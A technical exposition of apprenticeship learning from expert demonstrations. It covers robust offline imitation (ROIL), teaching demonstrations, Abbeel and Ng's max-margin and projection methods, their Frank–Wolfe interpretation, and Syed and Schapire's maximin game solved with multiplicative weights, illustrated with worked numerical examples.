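Each state supplies half of the data, so the estimate gives each state half of the time. No policy achieves this exactly. The linear-programming method of Syed and colleagues, which Doko and colleagues run with weights of either sign, chooses the policy whose largest gap from the estimate is smallest. That policy is equivalent to always taking a₁ with probability 0.55 and always taking a₂ in the first state with probability 0.45. If the true reward is 1 for taking a₁ in the first state and 0 otherwise, the expert earns 9.08 and the apprentice earns 5, even though the data show the right action in both states. Requiring positive weights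 only changes the 0.55 to 0.52. (The formula that Doko and colleagues print for the expert's occupancy measure gives a negative number here, but recomputing it from the transition probabilities leaves their conclusion intact.)

A thousand more examples in the same proportions would produce the same estimate. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a popular method that trains a policy whose behavior is indistinguishable from the expert's data, fails here for the same reason. Doko and colleagues acknowledge that complete coverage of the states is rare in practice. The example shows what happens when the data are not genuine trajectories. It does not contradict the guarantee for the linear-programming method, which assumes that they are.

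Their remedy, ROIL (robust offline imitation learning), uses the data only as evidence of what the expert does in each recorded state. It works as follows:

1. Consider every policy that takes the recorded action in each recorded state. In other states the policy can do anything. If the expert is deterministic, its own policy is in this set.
2. For each basis reward, find the highest and the lowest basis value that any policy in the set can reach. This takes 2k ordinary planning problems.
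3. Choose the policy in the set whose largest distance from any of these extremes is as small as possible. This is a single linear program over occupancy measures.

The result minimises the apprentice's worst shortfall across all experts that fit the data and all weights whose absolute values sum to at most one. Geometrically, it is the centre of the set of plausible basis values. In the two-state environment, only one policy fits the data, so ROIL recovers the expert's policy exactly.

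Doko and colleagues tested ROIL on a 40 by 40 gridworld, using an optimal expert and up to 10,000 recorded state-action pairs. With genuine expert trajectories, the linear-programming method did very well. They then had a random policy choose the states, with the expert supplying only the actions. The methods that match occupancy measures did badly on these data, and adding more did not reliably help. ROIL did well in both cases, though it was conservative with small datasets. The test suits ROIL, since the grid has only 1,600 states and the larger datasets probably covered many of them. The apprentice also knew the transition probabilities.

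ROIL gains robustness by ignoring how often each state appears in the data, but this can discard useful information. Suppose that a₁ leads from the starting state to a good state that earns 1 at every later step, while a₂ leads to a bad state that earns −1. The expert takes a₁, but the data contain only the good state. A method that uses the state frequencies can infer that the expert took a₁. ROIL has no example from the starting state, so its apprentice takes each action half the time. With γ = 0.9, the expert earns a discounted total of 9, while the apprentice earns 0 on average.

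A designer who partly trusts the state frequencies can require ROIL's plausible policies to have basis values close to the estimate. The apprentice's loss is then at most the largest error in the estimated basis values plus the tolerance allowed by that requirement, which is essentially the guarantee of the linear-programming method. Another version, ROIL-P, discards weights under which the recorded behaviour would be far from optimal. This made it much less cautious in the experiments, but it only makes sense if the expert is good. Even the basic version makes the apprentice repeat whatever the expert did in recorded states, including mistakes.

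### Demonstrations chosen to teach

An expert who knows that an apprentice is watching may deliberately act differently. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat apprenticeship as a game in which a person and a robot both want to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows that reward. The person acts first while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone.

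Their example has two basis rewards, the number of paperclips and the number of staples, with weights θ and 1 − θ. The person can make two items in any combination, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, a person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is below a half, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, the total is 92(1 − θ) = 51 if both make only staples, the same as if both make equal numbers of each.

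For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a rule for choosing a demonstration when the reward is a weighted sum. The demonstrator picks the trajectory τ that maximises

θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) contains the trajectory's basis totals, φ_θ contains the totals that the learner would expect from someone with weights θ, and η sets the importance of teaching. The first term is the reward that the demonstrator earns. The second is a penalty for basis totals that would mislead a learner that matches them.

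The researchers tested this rule on a grid where each basis reward was a smooth bump centred on a known point. The learner used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for weights that account for the observed basis totals and assumes that the demonstrator is good but not perfect. It then acted from a random starting position. They drew 500 sets of weights, with 3 or 10 basis rewards, and compared the teaching demonstrator with one that simply maximised its own reward. With the teaching demonstrator, the learner lost significantly less reward through its errors and recovered the reward function significantly better on two measures. In one illustrated case, the teaching demonstrator visited both areas of high reward, while the other went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the learner found out about little else.

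The teacher's advantage depended on how close to perfect the learner assumed the teacher's behaviour to be. A learner that assumed nearly random behaviour learned almost nothing. One that assumed perfect behaviour also did worse, because many different weights lead to the same perfect path and the teacher could not show the learner which were correct. The teacher in this experiment was a program that knew how the learner worked, so the result shows what good teaching could achieve, not what people do.

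Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, which first appeared in 2016, asked 60 people to cross a grid to a goal. Each of the three tile colours could either be safe or lose the participant two points. Half of the participants just did the task, while the other half knew that someone would watch them and then apply what they learned to a different grid. The teachers visited more of the safe colours and often went back and forth between them, returning to earlier tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the weights better from the teaching demonstrations, even though it assumed that the demonstrator was only doing the task. Teaching carried almost no penalty here because extra steps on safe tiles lost no points.

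Teaching demonstrations help an apprentice that infers weights and then plans with them. They are less useful to one that only matches basis values, because it will also reproduce the detours the expert took to teach. The estimator still measures what the expert did in the demonstrations, but the expert would act differently when working normally. A guarantee that the apprentice does as well as the expert then covers only the expert's performance in the demonstrations.

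An apprentice could try to allow for this by assuming that the demonstrator is teaching. If a teacher would always walk on grass to show that it is safe, then keeping to the pavement is strong evidence that grass is forbidden. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports that, in simulations, a demonstrator that taught and a learner that expected teaching reached full success twice as fast as a pair that did neither.

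Assuming that the expert is teaching is risky with real people. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proved that a learner that wrongly assumes teaching never does better than a literal learner whose demonstrator is teaching. When the demonstrator is just doing the task, the literal learner does at least as well as the other learner because it interprets the demonstrations correctly. Teaching the literal learner can then only improve the result. This doesn't settle which learner to build, since the two cases involve different demonstrators. In theory, a learner that assumes teaching should still be better when people do teach. But on the data from Ho and colleagues' participants, the literal learner was slightly more accurate even with those who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan found some evidence that this was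 because people vary in how much they teach. For now, interpreting demonstrations literally seems safer.

The expert may also need to teach the learner the basis. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, consider a learner that doesn't know all the features the true reward depends on. They define the teaching risk, which measures how far from optimal a policy can be while still looking optimal to the learner. They suggest that the expert reduce this risk by telling the learner about missing features.

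Recent work has studied how to choose demonstrations systematically. An optimal demonstration rules out all weights under which some alternative would have been better, so a teacher can choose a small set of demonstrations that together rule out as many weights as possible. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) applies this idea with the roles reversed, so that people learn the weights behind a robot's behaviour.

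Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, let the teacher choose the environments as well. They proved that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the weights uncertain. That uncertainty is harmless if the apprentice stays in that environment, but it may cause mistakes in others. In their experiments, a teacher chose from a set of gridworlds with different layouts, and the learner used Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method. The learner made no harmful errors on layouts it had not seen, but it lost substantial reward when given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback. They also compared full demonstrations with other kinds of feedback, such as saying which of two trajectories is better. Demonstrations narrowed down the weights most when the learner received only five pieces of feedback, but comparisons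 did so when feedback was unlimited. The teacher in these experiments knew the exact weights, unlike a human expert who can do the task but can't write down its reward.

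## Matching the expert: the max-margin and projection methods

Once the apprentice has estimated the expert's basis values, it can look for a policy with nearly the same values. Abbeel and Ng gave two methods, the max-margin method and the projection method. Both solve a series of ordinary planning problems, each of which involves finding the best policy for known weights. We assume for now that the apprentice knows the expert's basis values exactly, so we can ignore errors in the recordings.

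### Why matching is enough

Let μ be the vector of a policy's k basis values V₁, …, V_k, μ_E the same vector for the expert, and w the vector of weights. The policy's value is then w·μ = w₁V₁ + … + w_kV_k. The length of a vector w, written ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so ‖μ − μ_E‖ is the straight-line distance between the policy's basis values and the expert's.

Suppose that this distance is at most ε. Then for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most one,

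|w·μ − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because ‖w‖ is at most the sum of the absolute weights. Squaring that sum gives the squared weights plus products that can't be negative. The apprentice's value is therefore within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are.

In the running example, a policy with basis values (4.5, 4.5) is 0.707 from the expert's (4, 5). This policy is worth 4.5 under both the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), while the expert's policy is worth 4.1 under the first and 4.9 under the second. Both differences are 0.4, well below 0.707. The largest possible difference is 0.5, which occurs when one basis reward has all the weight.

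Straight-line distance is thus a cautious measure. Only the largest gap on any single basis value matters for these weights, and the distance can be up to √k times that gap. The distance is exact if the weights can be any vector of length at most one. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) use this larger set in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* and point out that matching is then a worst-case problem. The worst weights point from the apprentice's basis values towards the expert's, and under them the apprentice falls short by the full distance.

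### The max-margin method

The apprentice can compute the basis values of any one policy, but it can't list all the policies and choose the closest. Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method builds up a short list instead:

1. Choose any policy and compute its basis values.
2. Find the weights, with length at most one, that make the expert's smallest lead over the listed policies as large as possible. Call this lead t.
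3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Find the best policy for these weights.
5. Compute its basis values, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2, the inverse reinforcement learning step, produces a guess at the expert's reward under which the expert clearly beats every policy found so far. Step 4 then finds a policy that does at least as well as the expert under that guess. Once this policy is added to the list, the expert no longer beats every policy on the list under the old weights, so the next guess must be different.

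Written out, step 2 is the problem of maximising t subject to

w·μ_E ≥ w·μⱼ + t for every listed policy j, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

Without the limit on length, doubling the weights would double the lead. Because the length involves squares, the problem is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem with good solvers. Ng and Russell had used a similar step, but their constraints allowed a linear program.

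A support vector machine can also solve this problem. The expert's point gets the label +1 and the listed policies' points get −1. The machine finds the flat surface that separates the two classes by the widest margin, and w is perpendicular to that surface. The distance from the expert's point to the nearest point that a mix of the listed policies can reach is t, and w points from that nearest point to the expert's point.

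When the method stops, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert for any allowed weight vector, but which policy does so depends on the weights. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the apprentice can use the mixed policy whose basis values are nearest to the expert's. That mixed policy is within ε of the expert under all allowed weights, by the inequality above.

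Suppose the apprentice in the running example starts with always D, which has basis values (0, 0). The first weights point towards (4, 5), and t is 6.40. Scaled to (4, 5), these weights give actions A to D scores of 40, 50, 54 and 0, so the best policy is always C. Mixes of C and D reach every point between (0, 0) and (6, 6). The nearest of these to the expert is (4.5, 4.5), so t falls to 0.707 and the next weights are proportional to (−0.5, 0.5), which make always B the best policy. The expert's point lies inside the triangle formed by the points for D, C and B, so t is now zero and the method stops.

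The mix that reaches (4, 5) uses C with probability 2/3, B with probability 1/10 and D with probability 7/30. The expert uses the same proportions, but draws at every step, while the apprentice draws once at the start. This match depends on the starting policy. If the apprentice starts with the policy "always A", the method finds B and then D, and the final mix is the earlier one of 0.4 A, 0.5 B and 0.1 D, which never uses C.

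### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng's second method needs no quadratic program during the loop. Instead of choosing the best mix of all the policies found so far, it keeps one current mix and adjusts it. Let x be the basis values of that mix. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Set the weights to w = μ_E − x. Their length is the current distance to the expert, and the method stops if this is at most ε.
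2. Find the best policy for these weights and compute its basis values v.
3. Move x along the straight line towards v, to the point on that line closest to the expert.

The last step replaces x with x + λ(v − x), where

λ = (v − x)·(μ_E − x) / ‖v − x‖².

The number λ is also the new policy's probability in the mix, and the probabilities of the earlier policies are multiplied by 1 − λ. The table shows the first three iterations on the running example, again starting with always D.

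| Weights | Policy found | Mix afterwards | Basis values of the mix | Distance to the expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | D | all D | (0, 0) | 6.40 |
| (4, 5) | C | 0.750 C, 0.250 D | (4.5, 4.5) | 0.707 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | B | 0.676 C, 0.099 B, 0.225 D | (4.054, 5.045) | 0.070 |
| (−0.054, −0.045) | D | 0.669 C, 0.098 B, 0.233 D | (4.011, 4.991) | 0.015 |

After finding C and B, the projection method is still 0.070 from the expert, whereas the max-margin method has already matched the expert. Both methods have the same three policies, but the projection method can't raise the probability of D relative to C until it finds D again, which it does in the third iteration.

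Both weights in that iteration are negative because the mix has slightly overshot the expert on both basis values. They measure the remaining error and are not a sensible estimate of anyone's preferences.

### A bound on the number of iterations

Abbeel and Ng proved that both methods stop after a number of iterations of order

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)).

The proof shows that each iteration must shrink the distance to the expert by at least a certain factor:

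1. Let d be the distance from the current mix to the expert. The new policy is the best one for weights that point from the mix to the expert, so it scores at least as high as the expert on those weights. Its point therefore lies level with the expert's in that direction, or beyond it.
2. The least helpful case is a point exactly level with the expert's but far off to one side, at a distance s. The mix, the expert and the new policy then form a triangle with a right angle at the expert and short sides d and s. The next mix is the point on the long side nearest to the expert, at a distance of d·s/√(s² + d²). A new point beyond the expert's brings the mix at least this close.
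3. With basis rewards between 0 and 1, each basis value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no two policies can be further apart than D = √k/(1 − γ). The new distance is therefore at most d·D/√(D² + d²).
4. As long as d is above ε, every iteration multiplies it by at most D/√(D² + ε²). Since it starts at D or less, it is at most ε after ln(D/ε) / (½ ln(1 + ε²/D²)) iterations.
5. For x between 0 and 1, ln(1 + x) is at least x/2. Hence 4(D²/ε²) ln(D/ε) iterations are enough when ε is at most D, which has the order stated above.

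The argument covers the max-margin method too, because it chooses the nearest of all the available mixes and that can't be further away than the projection method's next point. (In the lemma for a single iteration, Abbeel and Ng print k/(1 − γ) where the length should be √k/(1 − γ). The proof of the theorem uses the right one.)

Planners for large problems rarely find the exact best policy. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) adapts the proof to a planner that may fall short of the best policy by up to ε_RL. The resulting bound on the number of iterations has ε² − ε_RL in the denominator instead of ε². When the mix is at distance ε from the expert, the expert scores only ε² higher under the weights μ_E − x, so a planner with an error that large may return a policy no better than the current mix. If the weights are rescaled to length one, the planning error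 must stay roughly below ε. The last line of the proof bounds a logarithm in the wrong direction, but with exact planning, the inequality in step 5 fixes this. The paper's quantum algorithm has the same bound on the number of iterations. Each iteration scales better with k and the number of actions, but worse with ε and 1 − γ.

The bound is loose in the running example. For ε = 0.1, the formula in step 4 gives about 198,000 iterations, but the projection method needs two, partly because this expert is easy to match.

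### The projection method as a Frank–Wolfe method

In 1956, Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a method for minimising a smooth bowl-shaped function over a region with flat sides. At each step it finds the corner of the region that lies furthest in the direction of steepest descent, then moves part of the way towards that corner. Zahavy and colleagues showed that the projection method does exactly this. The function is half the squared distance to the expert,

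h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖²,

and the region is the set of basis values that policies can reach. The direction of steepest descent at x is μ_E − x, which is also the projection method's weight vector. Finding the furthest corner in that direction therefore means finding the best policy for those weights, a point that *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (2021) restates in the same terms.

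Projected gradient descent, a more familiar approach, would step towards the expert and then return to the nearest point in the region. Finding that point requires a description of the whole region, which has up to |A|^|S| corners for |S| states and |A| actions. The Frank–Wolfe method avoids such projections. Zahavy and colleagues note the irony that Abbeel and Ng called their version the projection method, although it does make a smaller projection onto a line.

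The older theory of the Frank–Wolfe method gives a slightly better bound. After t iterations, h is within 2D²/(t + 1) of its smallest possible value. If the expert's basis values are reachable, that value is zero and the distance is at most ε after about

4D²/ε² = 4k/((1 − γ)²ε²)

iterations. The logarithm in Abbeel and Ng's bound is gone. With ε = 0.1, the figure for the running example drops from 198,000 to 80,000. If the expert's basis values come from recordings and lie outside the region, λ may fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and Zahavy and colleagues restrict it to that range so that the mix remains a real policy.

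The speed of the Frank–Wolfe method depends heavily on where the expert lies in the region. The expert in the running example is well inside it, so the method converges at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. An expert who is optimal for some reward that isn't zero everywhere lies on the boundary, where the method can be much slower.

Suppose the expert takes B half of the time and C the other half, which gives basis values of (3, 8). This expert is optimal for the weights (0.4, 0.6). Starting from always D, the projection method finds B, A and C in turn, then keeps alternating between B and C. Its distance to the expert is 1.60 after three iterations, 0.61 after ten and 0.18 after a hundred, and it needs about 325 iterations to get below 0.1. The mix always contains a little of A and D, which keeps it inside the region. Each step towards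 B or C moves the mix mostly parallel to the edge where the expert lies, and barely closer to that edge. The max-margin method also finds B, A and C, but it can then drop A and D from the mix and match the expert exactly.

Zahavy and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't require a quadratic program. Their version keeps a list of the policies in the mix and their probabilities. At each iteration it considers two moves, one towards the best policy for the current weights and one directly away from the worst policy in the mix, and takes the one with the steeper descent. Such "away steps" can remove A and D quickly, whereas the ordinary method only dilutes them. With away steps, the rate is linear even for an expert on the boundary:

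h(x_t) ≤ h(x₁) exp(−ρt), with ρ = (1 − γ)²C²/(8k).

This form of the bound assumes that the expert's basis values are reachable. C, the facial distance, depends on the shape of the region. It is the smallest distance between any face (a corner, an edge or a higher-dimensional side) and any mix of the corners not on that face. In the running example C is 1.41, the distance from always C to the line between always A and always B, so ρ is 0.00125. For the expert at (3, 8), this guarantees a distance of 0.1 after about 7,100 iterations, and halving the distance takes about 1,100 more. Under the ordinary bound, halving it raises the number of iterations from 80,000 to 320,000.

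C may be tiny, and nobody can calculate it for a large environment because that would require all the corners. The evidence that away steps help in practice comes from two small tests, each averaged over ten runs. One used a 5 by 5 gridworld with a single rewarding square, and the other used a three-lane driving simulator with rewards for speed, collisions and leaving the road. The version with away steps did clearly better than the ordinary one in both tests. The apprentice learned its policies and estimated their basis values by simulation, and the advantage grew as Zahavy and colleagues used more computation to make the learning and estimation accurate.

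A fast convergence rate is most useful when the apprentice must get very close to the expert's estimated basis values, which is seldom necessary if the estimates are rough. If an estimate is off by 0.5, reducing the apprentice's distance to it from 0.1 to 0.001 helps little.

### Tests on a gridworld

Abbeel and Ng's first experiment used the 128 by 128 grid described earlier, with its 64 regions of 16 by 16 squares. The agent started on a random square and could try to move in four directions, but 30% of attempts produced a random move instead. Abbeel and Ng drew the non-zero weights uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They discarded grids with fewer than two rewarding regions as uninteresting and rescaled the weights in the remaining grids to sum to one. The expert followed the optimal policy.

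The first experiment gave both methods the expert's exact basis values and tracked the distance to those values over 30 iterations, averaged over 40 runs. The two methods converged at similar rates, with the projection method slightly ahead. This is a little surprising, since the max-margin method always chooses the nearest mix of its policies. But the methods soon have different mixes and therefore different weights, which lead them to different policies. The policies the max-margin method finds are not guaranteed to be more useful.

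Next they estimated the basis values using between one and 100,000 expert trajectories and averaged the results over 20 grids. The earlier comparison with an apprentice that repeats the expert's recorded actions comes from this test. Two other baselines also copied actions, but used a single rule for each region. One took each action as often as the expert had in that region, and the other always took the expert's most common action there.

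With few recordings, the regional rules did better than copying square by square, because one recorded action could guide the apprentice on all 256 squares of a region. But adding recordings never brought them up to the expert's performance. An expert heading for a particular part of a region has to move differently on different sides of that part, and one rule per region can't express this. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice used the same regions only to describe the reward, and then planned a separate action for every square.

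### Five ways to drive

The second experiment used a simulated highway on which the apprentice's car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others. Its five actions were to steer into one of the three lanes or to drive off the road on the left or right. Because it couldn't brake, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. The two-minute demonstrations, each with 1,200 recorded moments, covered five styles:

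- nice: avoid collisions above all, then prefer lanes further to the right, with driving off the road as the last choice;
- nasty: hit as many cars as possible;
- right lane nice: drive in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting cars there;
- right lane nasty: drive off the road on the right, but return to hit cars in the right lane;
- middle lane: stay in the middle lane and ignore the other cars, hitting any that are in the way.

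For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 iterations, planning on a simplified grid of states, and picked one of the policies by inspection. The table gives the percentage of time the expert and the apprentice spent in each situation, with the expert's figure first. It omits driving off the road on the left, which neither did more than 0.04% of the time.

| Style | In collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off the road on the right |
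| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nice | 0 / 0.01 | 13.3 / 9.0 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 |
| Nasty | 11.7 / 13.3 | 6.3 / 10.5 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Right lane nice | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 |
| Middle lane | 6.0 / 5.4 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

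The expert's style is recognisable in the apprentice's driving in every row. The match is loosest for the nasty style, where the apprentice spent 15 percentage points less time in the middle lane than the expert. The nasty driver was trying to hit cars and didn't care about lanes, and the apprentice is close to the expert on collisions.

The experiment shows that the method can learn a driving style from very little data, but it doesn't test the guarantee. The demonstrator drove without a written reward function, so Abbeel and Ng had no true value to compare and judged the result by whether the style looked right. A person also chose the final policy from about thirty, and a single policy might not match the expert as well as the best mix of them does. The expert's lane figures for the two right-lane styles are identical except that the values for the right lane and the right-hand verge are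 swapped. Two separate drives would be very unlikely to produce exactly the same counts, so one of the rows may contain a copying error.

### As good as the expert, and as bad

The matching inequality prevents the apprentice from doing much worse than the expert, but also from doing much better. Syed and Schapire objected to this upper limit and demonstrated it in a driving simulator with two experts. The first always drove at top speed and didn't care about collisions, hitting 1.1 cars per second. The second drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, averaging 2.23 collisions and 8.0 departures from the road per second. In both cases, the projection method produced an apprentice with the same speed as its expert and exactly the same collision and off-road rates.

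In the running example, both methods start from always D, and the first policy they find is always C. Under positive weights, the apprentice could stop there and do better than the expert. Instead, both methods treat the excess as an error and mix C with D, which earns nothing, until the basis values fall to about (4, 5). With equal weights, this lowers the apprentice's value from 6 to 4.5.

The loss is reasonable if the weights can have either sign, since only an exact match is then guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert. If the expert is already optimal, matching loses nothing.

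The upper limit does not apply to the whole list of policies, because the policy "always C" is still on it. A designer who inspects the list may recognise C as better than the expert and choose it. Abbeel and Ng relied on such inspection in their driving experiment, but it requires someone who can recognise good behaviour and has time to look. To prefer C without help, the apprentice has to know that more of each basis reward is good.

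## Doing better than the expert: positive weights and the worst-case game

Matching, which Gammelli and colleagues still teach in their 2026 textbook, guarantees only that the apprentice performs comparably to the expert. Syed and Schapire's maximin objective lets the apprentice outperform the expert, provided that the weights are positive.

### The worst case over positive weights

Call Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π_E) the apprentice's lead on the i-th basis reward. Its lead in true value is then

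V(π) − V(π_E) = Σᵢ wᵢ [Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π_E)].

Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, this is a weighted average of the k leads. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, and it equals that number when the smallest lead has all the weight. The worst possible weights therefore put everything on the basis reward where the apprentice's lead is smallest. An apprentice that knows nothing more about the weights can protect itself by making this smallest lead as large as possible:

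v* = max over π of min over i of [Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π_E)].

A policy that achieves this maximum is worth at least V(π_E) + v* under every positive weighting.

In the running example, the expert's basis values are (4, 5). If the apprentice takes B with probability p and C otherwise, its basis values are 6 − 6p and 6 + 4p, so its leads over the expert are 2 − 6p and 1 + 4p. The first lead falls as p rises and the second grows, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at p = 0.1. Taking C 90% of the time and B 10% of the time gives basis values of (5.4, 6.4) and a lead of 1.4 on both. Mixing in A instead of B would not help, because it would push the second lead below 1.

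The maximin policy and the mix that the matching methods found when they started from always D both use B 10% of the time. The matching mix also puts 7/30 of its probability (23%) on D, which earns nothing, because it has to reproduce the expert's shortfall. The maximin policy puts that 23% on C instead. Always C is worth 6 more than always D on each basis value, so this change raises each basis value by 7/30 × 6 = 1.4.

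### A game between policies and weights

We can treat the maximum and the minimum in the objective as moves in a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. One player chooses the apprentice's policy to make the lead large, while an imaginary opponent chooses the weights to make it small. The table gives the leads for the running example.

| | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
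| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead on the first basis reward | 6 | −4 | 2 | −4 |
| Lead on the second basis reward | −5 | 5 | 1 | −5 |
| Lead under the weights (0.4, 0.6) | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −4.6 |

The first two rows are the game matrix. The apprentice chooses a mix of columns, which is a mixed policy, and the opponent chooses a mix of rows, which is a set of positive weights. In general the matrix has k rows and one column for every deterministic stationary policy.

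As written, the objective makes the apprentice move first, so the opponent can tailor the weights to its policy. This looks like a disadvantage. But John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the order makes no difference when both players may mix:

max over policies of min over weights = min over weights of max over policies.

The last row of the table confirms this for the example. If the opponent moves first and announces the weights (0.4, 0.6), no policy beats the expert by more than 1.4. If the apprentice moves first and chooses 90% C and 10% B, it beats the expert by at least 1.4 whatever weights the opponent chooses. The game value is therefore 1.4.

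The opponent chooses the weights that make B and C equally good. With weight w on the first basis reward, B's lead over the expert is 5 − 9w and C's is 1 + w, and these are equal at w = 0.4. A larger w would increase C's lead and a smaller one would increase B's, so either would help the apprentice. The weights (0.4, 0.6) therefore make the expert hardest to beat, but they are not evidence of which weights the expert had in mind.

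The game value is never negative. Syed and colleagues prove this by noting that the apprentice could always use the expert's own policy, for a lead of zero. Syed and Schapire needed a longer proof because their apprentice mixes deterministic policies, while the expert may randomize at every step, as the one in the example does. In their proof, the opponent chooses the weights first. The apprentice then faces an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, and the expert can't do better than that policy.

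Letting the opponent move first also shows that the game value v* is positive exactly when the expert's policy isn't optimal for any positive weights. If it is optimal for some, the opponent can announce those weights and no policy will beat the expert. Otherwise, some policy beats the expert whatever weights the opponent announces. In the picture of reachable basis values, the expert at (4, 5) lies inside the region and can be beaten by 1.4. The expert at (3, 8), who takes B and C half the time each, lies on the outer edge, where the game value is zero.

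Both proofs assume that the apprentice can do whatever the expert can. Paul Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star but the program can't learn to. A program that tries to match the human may then chase stars and score badly, even if it could have scored as well as the human. The maximin objective has the same weakness. If the apprentice always trails the expert on stars, the opponent can put all the weight on stars, and the apprentice will give up any number of points for a slightly better chance of collecting one. Christiano's suggestion for matching, that the human stop collecting stars, would work here too.

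### The multiplicative weights algorithm

A designer could solve a small game by linear programming on its matrix. That doesn't work for Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, which has far too many deterministic policies to list. (A later section describes a much smaller linear program for the same objective.) The apprentice can avoid writing out the matrix because, for any given weights, it can find the best column by solving one ordinary planning problem.

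It then needs a rule for changing the weights. Putting all the weight on the basis reward where the last policy had its smallest lead can make the apprentice cycle between policies. In the example, if the first basis reward starts with all the weight, the best policy is A, which does badly on the second. All the weight then moves to the second, and the best policy is B, which does badly on the first. The apprentice keeps alternating between A and B without ever trying C. An equal mix of A and B has basis values (5, 5), which gives no lead over the expert on the second basis reward. Christiano also warns against responding only to an opponent's last move, and names multiplicative weights as a simple method that does better.

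Syed and Schapire adapted such a method, which Schapire had developed with Yoav Freund for playing repeated games. They called the result MWAL, for Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning. It works as follows:

1. Choose the number of rounds T, and set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), which is a little below one. Give every basis reward a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one.
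3. Find the best policy for these weights.
4. Compute the basis values Vᵢ of that policy.
5. Rescale its lead on each basis reward to a number between 0 and 1, xᵢ = ((1 − γ)(Vᵢ − V̂ᵢ) + 2)/4, where V̂ᵢ is the expert's estimated basis value. Multiply the i-th weight by β to the power xᵢ.
6. Return to step 2 until T rounds are complete. The apprentice's policy is a mixed policy that draws each round's policy with probability 1/T.

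The fifth step reduces the relative weight of basis rewards on which the apprentice has a large lead, because β is below one and a larger exponent therefore gives a smaller result. The next policy then concentrates more on the basis rewards where the apprentice is behind. The leads are rescaled because they can range from −2/(1 − γ) to 2/(1 − γ) when basis rewards lie between −1 and 1.

With T = 100 in the running example, β is about 0.895. Under the equal starting weights, C is the best policy, with leads of 2 and 1. The rescaled leads are 0.55 and 0.525, so the first weight shrinks slightly faster than the second. After 100 rounds the weights have moved only from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.43, 0.57), and B becomes the best policy only when the first weight falls below 0.4. All 100 rounds therefore produce C, and the apprentice's guaranteed lead is 1 instead of 1.4.

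With T = 1,250, the algorithm plays C for about the first 500 rounds. After that it plays B once in every ten rounds, which is exactly the right proportion. The final mix includes the opening run of C, so B's share is only 6%, but the smallest lead has risen to 1.24.

Syed and colleagues later printed the update without the rescaling, using the raw lead as the exponent. In the example, this moves the weights 40 times as far in each round. Over 100 rounds, the algorithm picks C 70 times, B 20 times and A 10 times, which gives a lead of 1.2 on both basis rewards. It picks A because the weights now overshoot far enough to make A look best at times. This version does better than the original here, but the usual proof doesn't cover it because it requires exponents between 0 and 1.

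### Why it works, and how many rounds it needs

Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, his doctoral thesis, gives the proof in full. With exact planning and exact basis values for the expert, it goes as follows:

1. In every round the apprentice uses the best policy for the current weights. Whatever those weights are, its lead under them is at least v*. The average of these leads over all T rounds is therefore at least v* too.
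2. Let i be the basis reward on which the final mixed policy has its smallest lead, and follow the quantity ln(1/wᵢ) as the weights change. It starts at ln k, because every weight starts at 1/k, and it can't fall below zero, because no weight exceeds one.
3. In each round this quantity rises by at most ln(1/β) xᵢ − (1 − β) Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ. If the apprentice's lead under the current weights were much larger than its lead on i in round after round, the quantity would eventually become negative, which is impossible.
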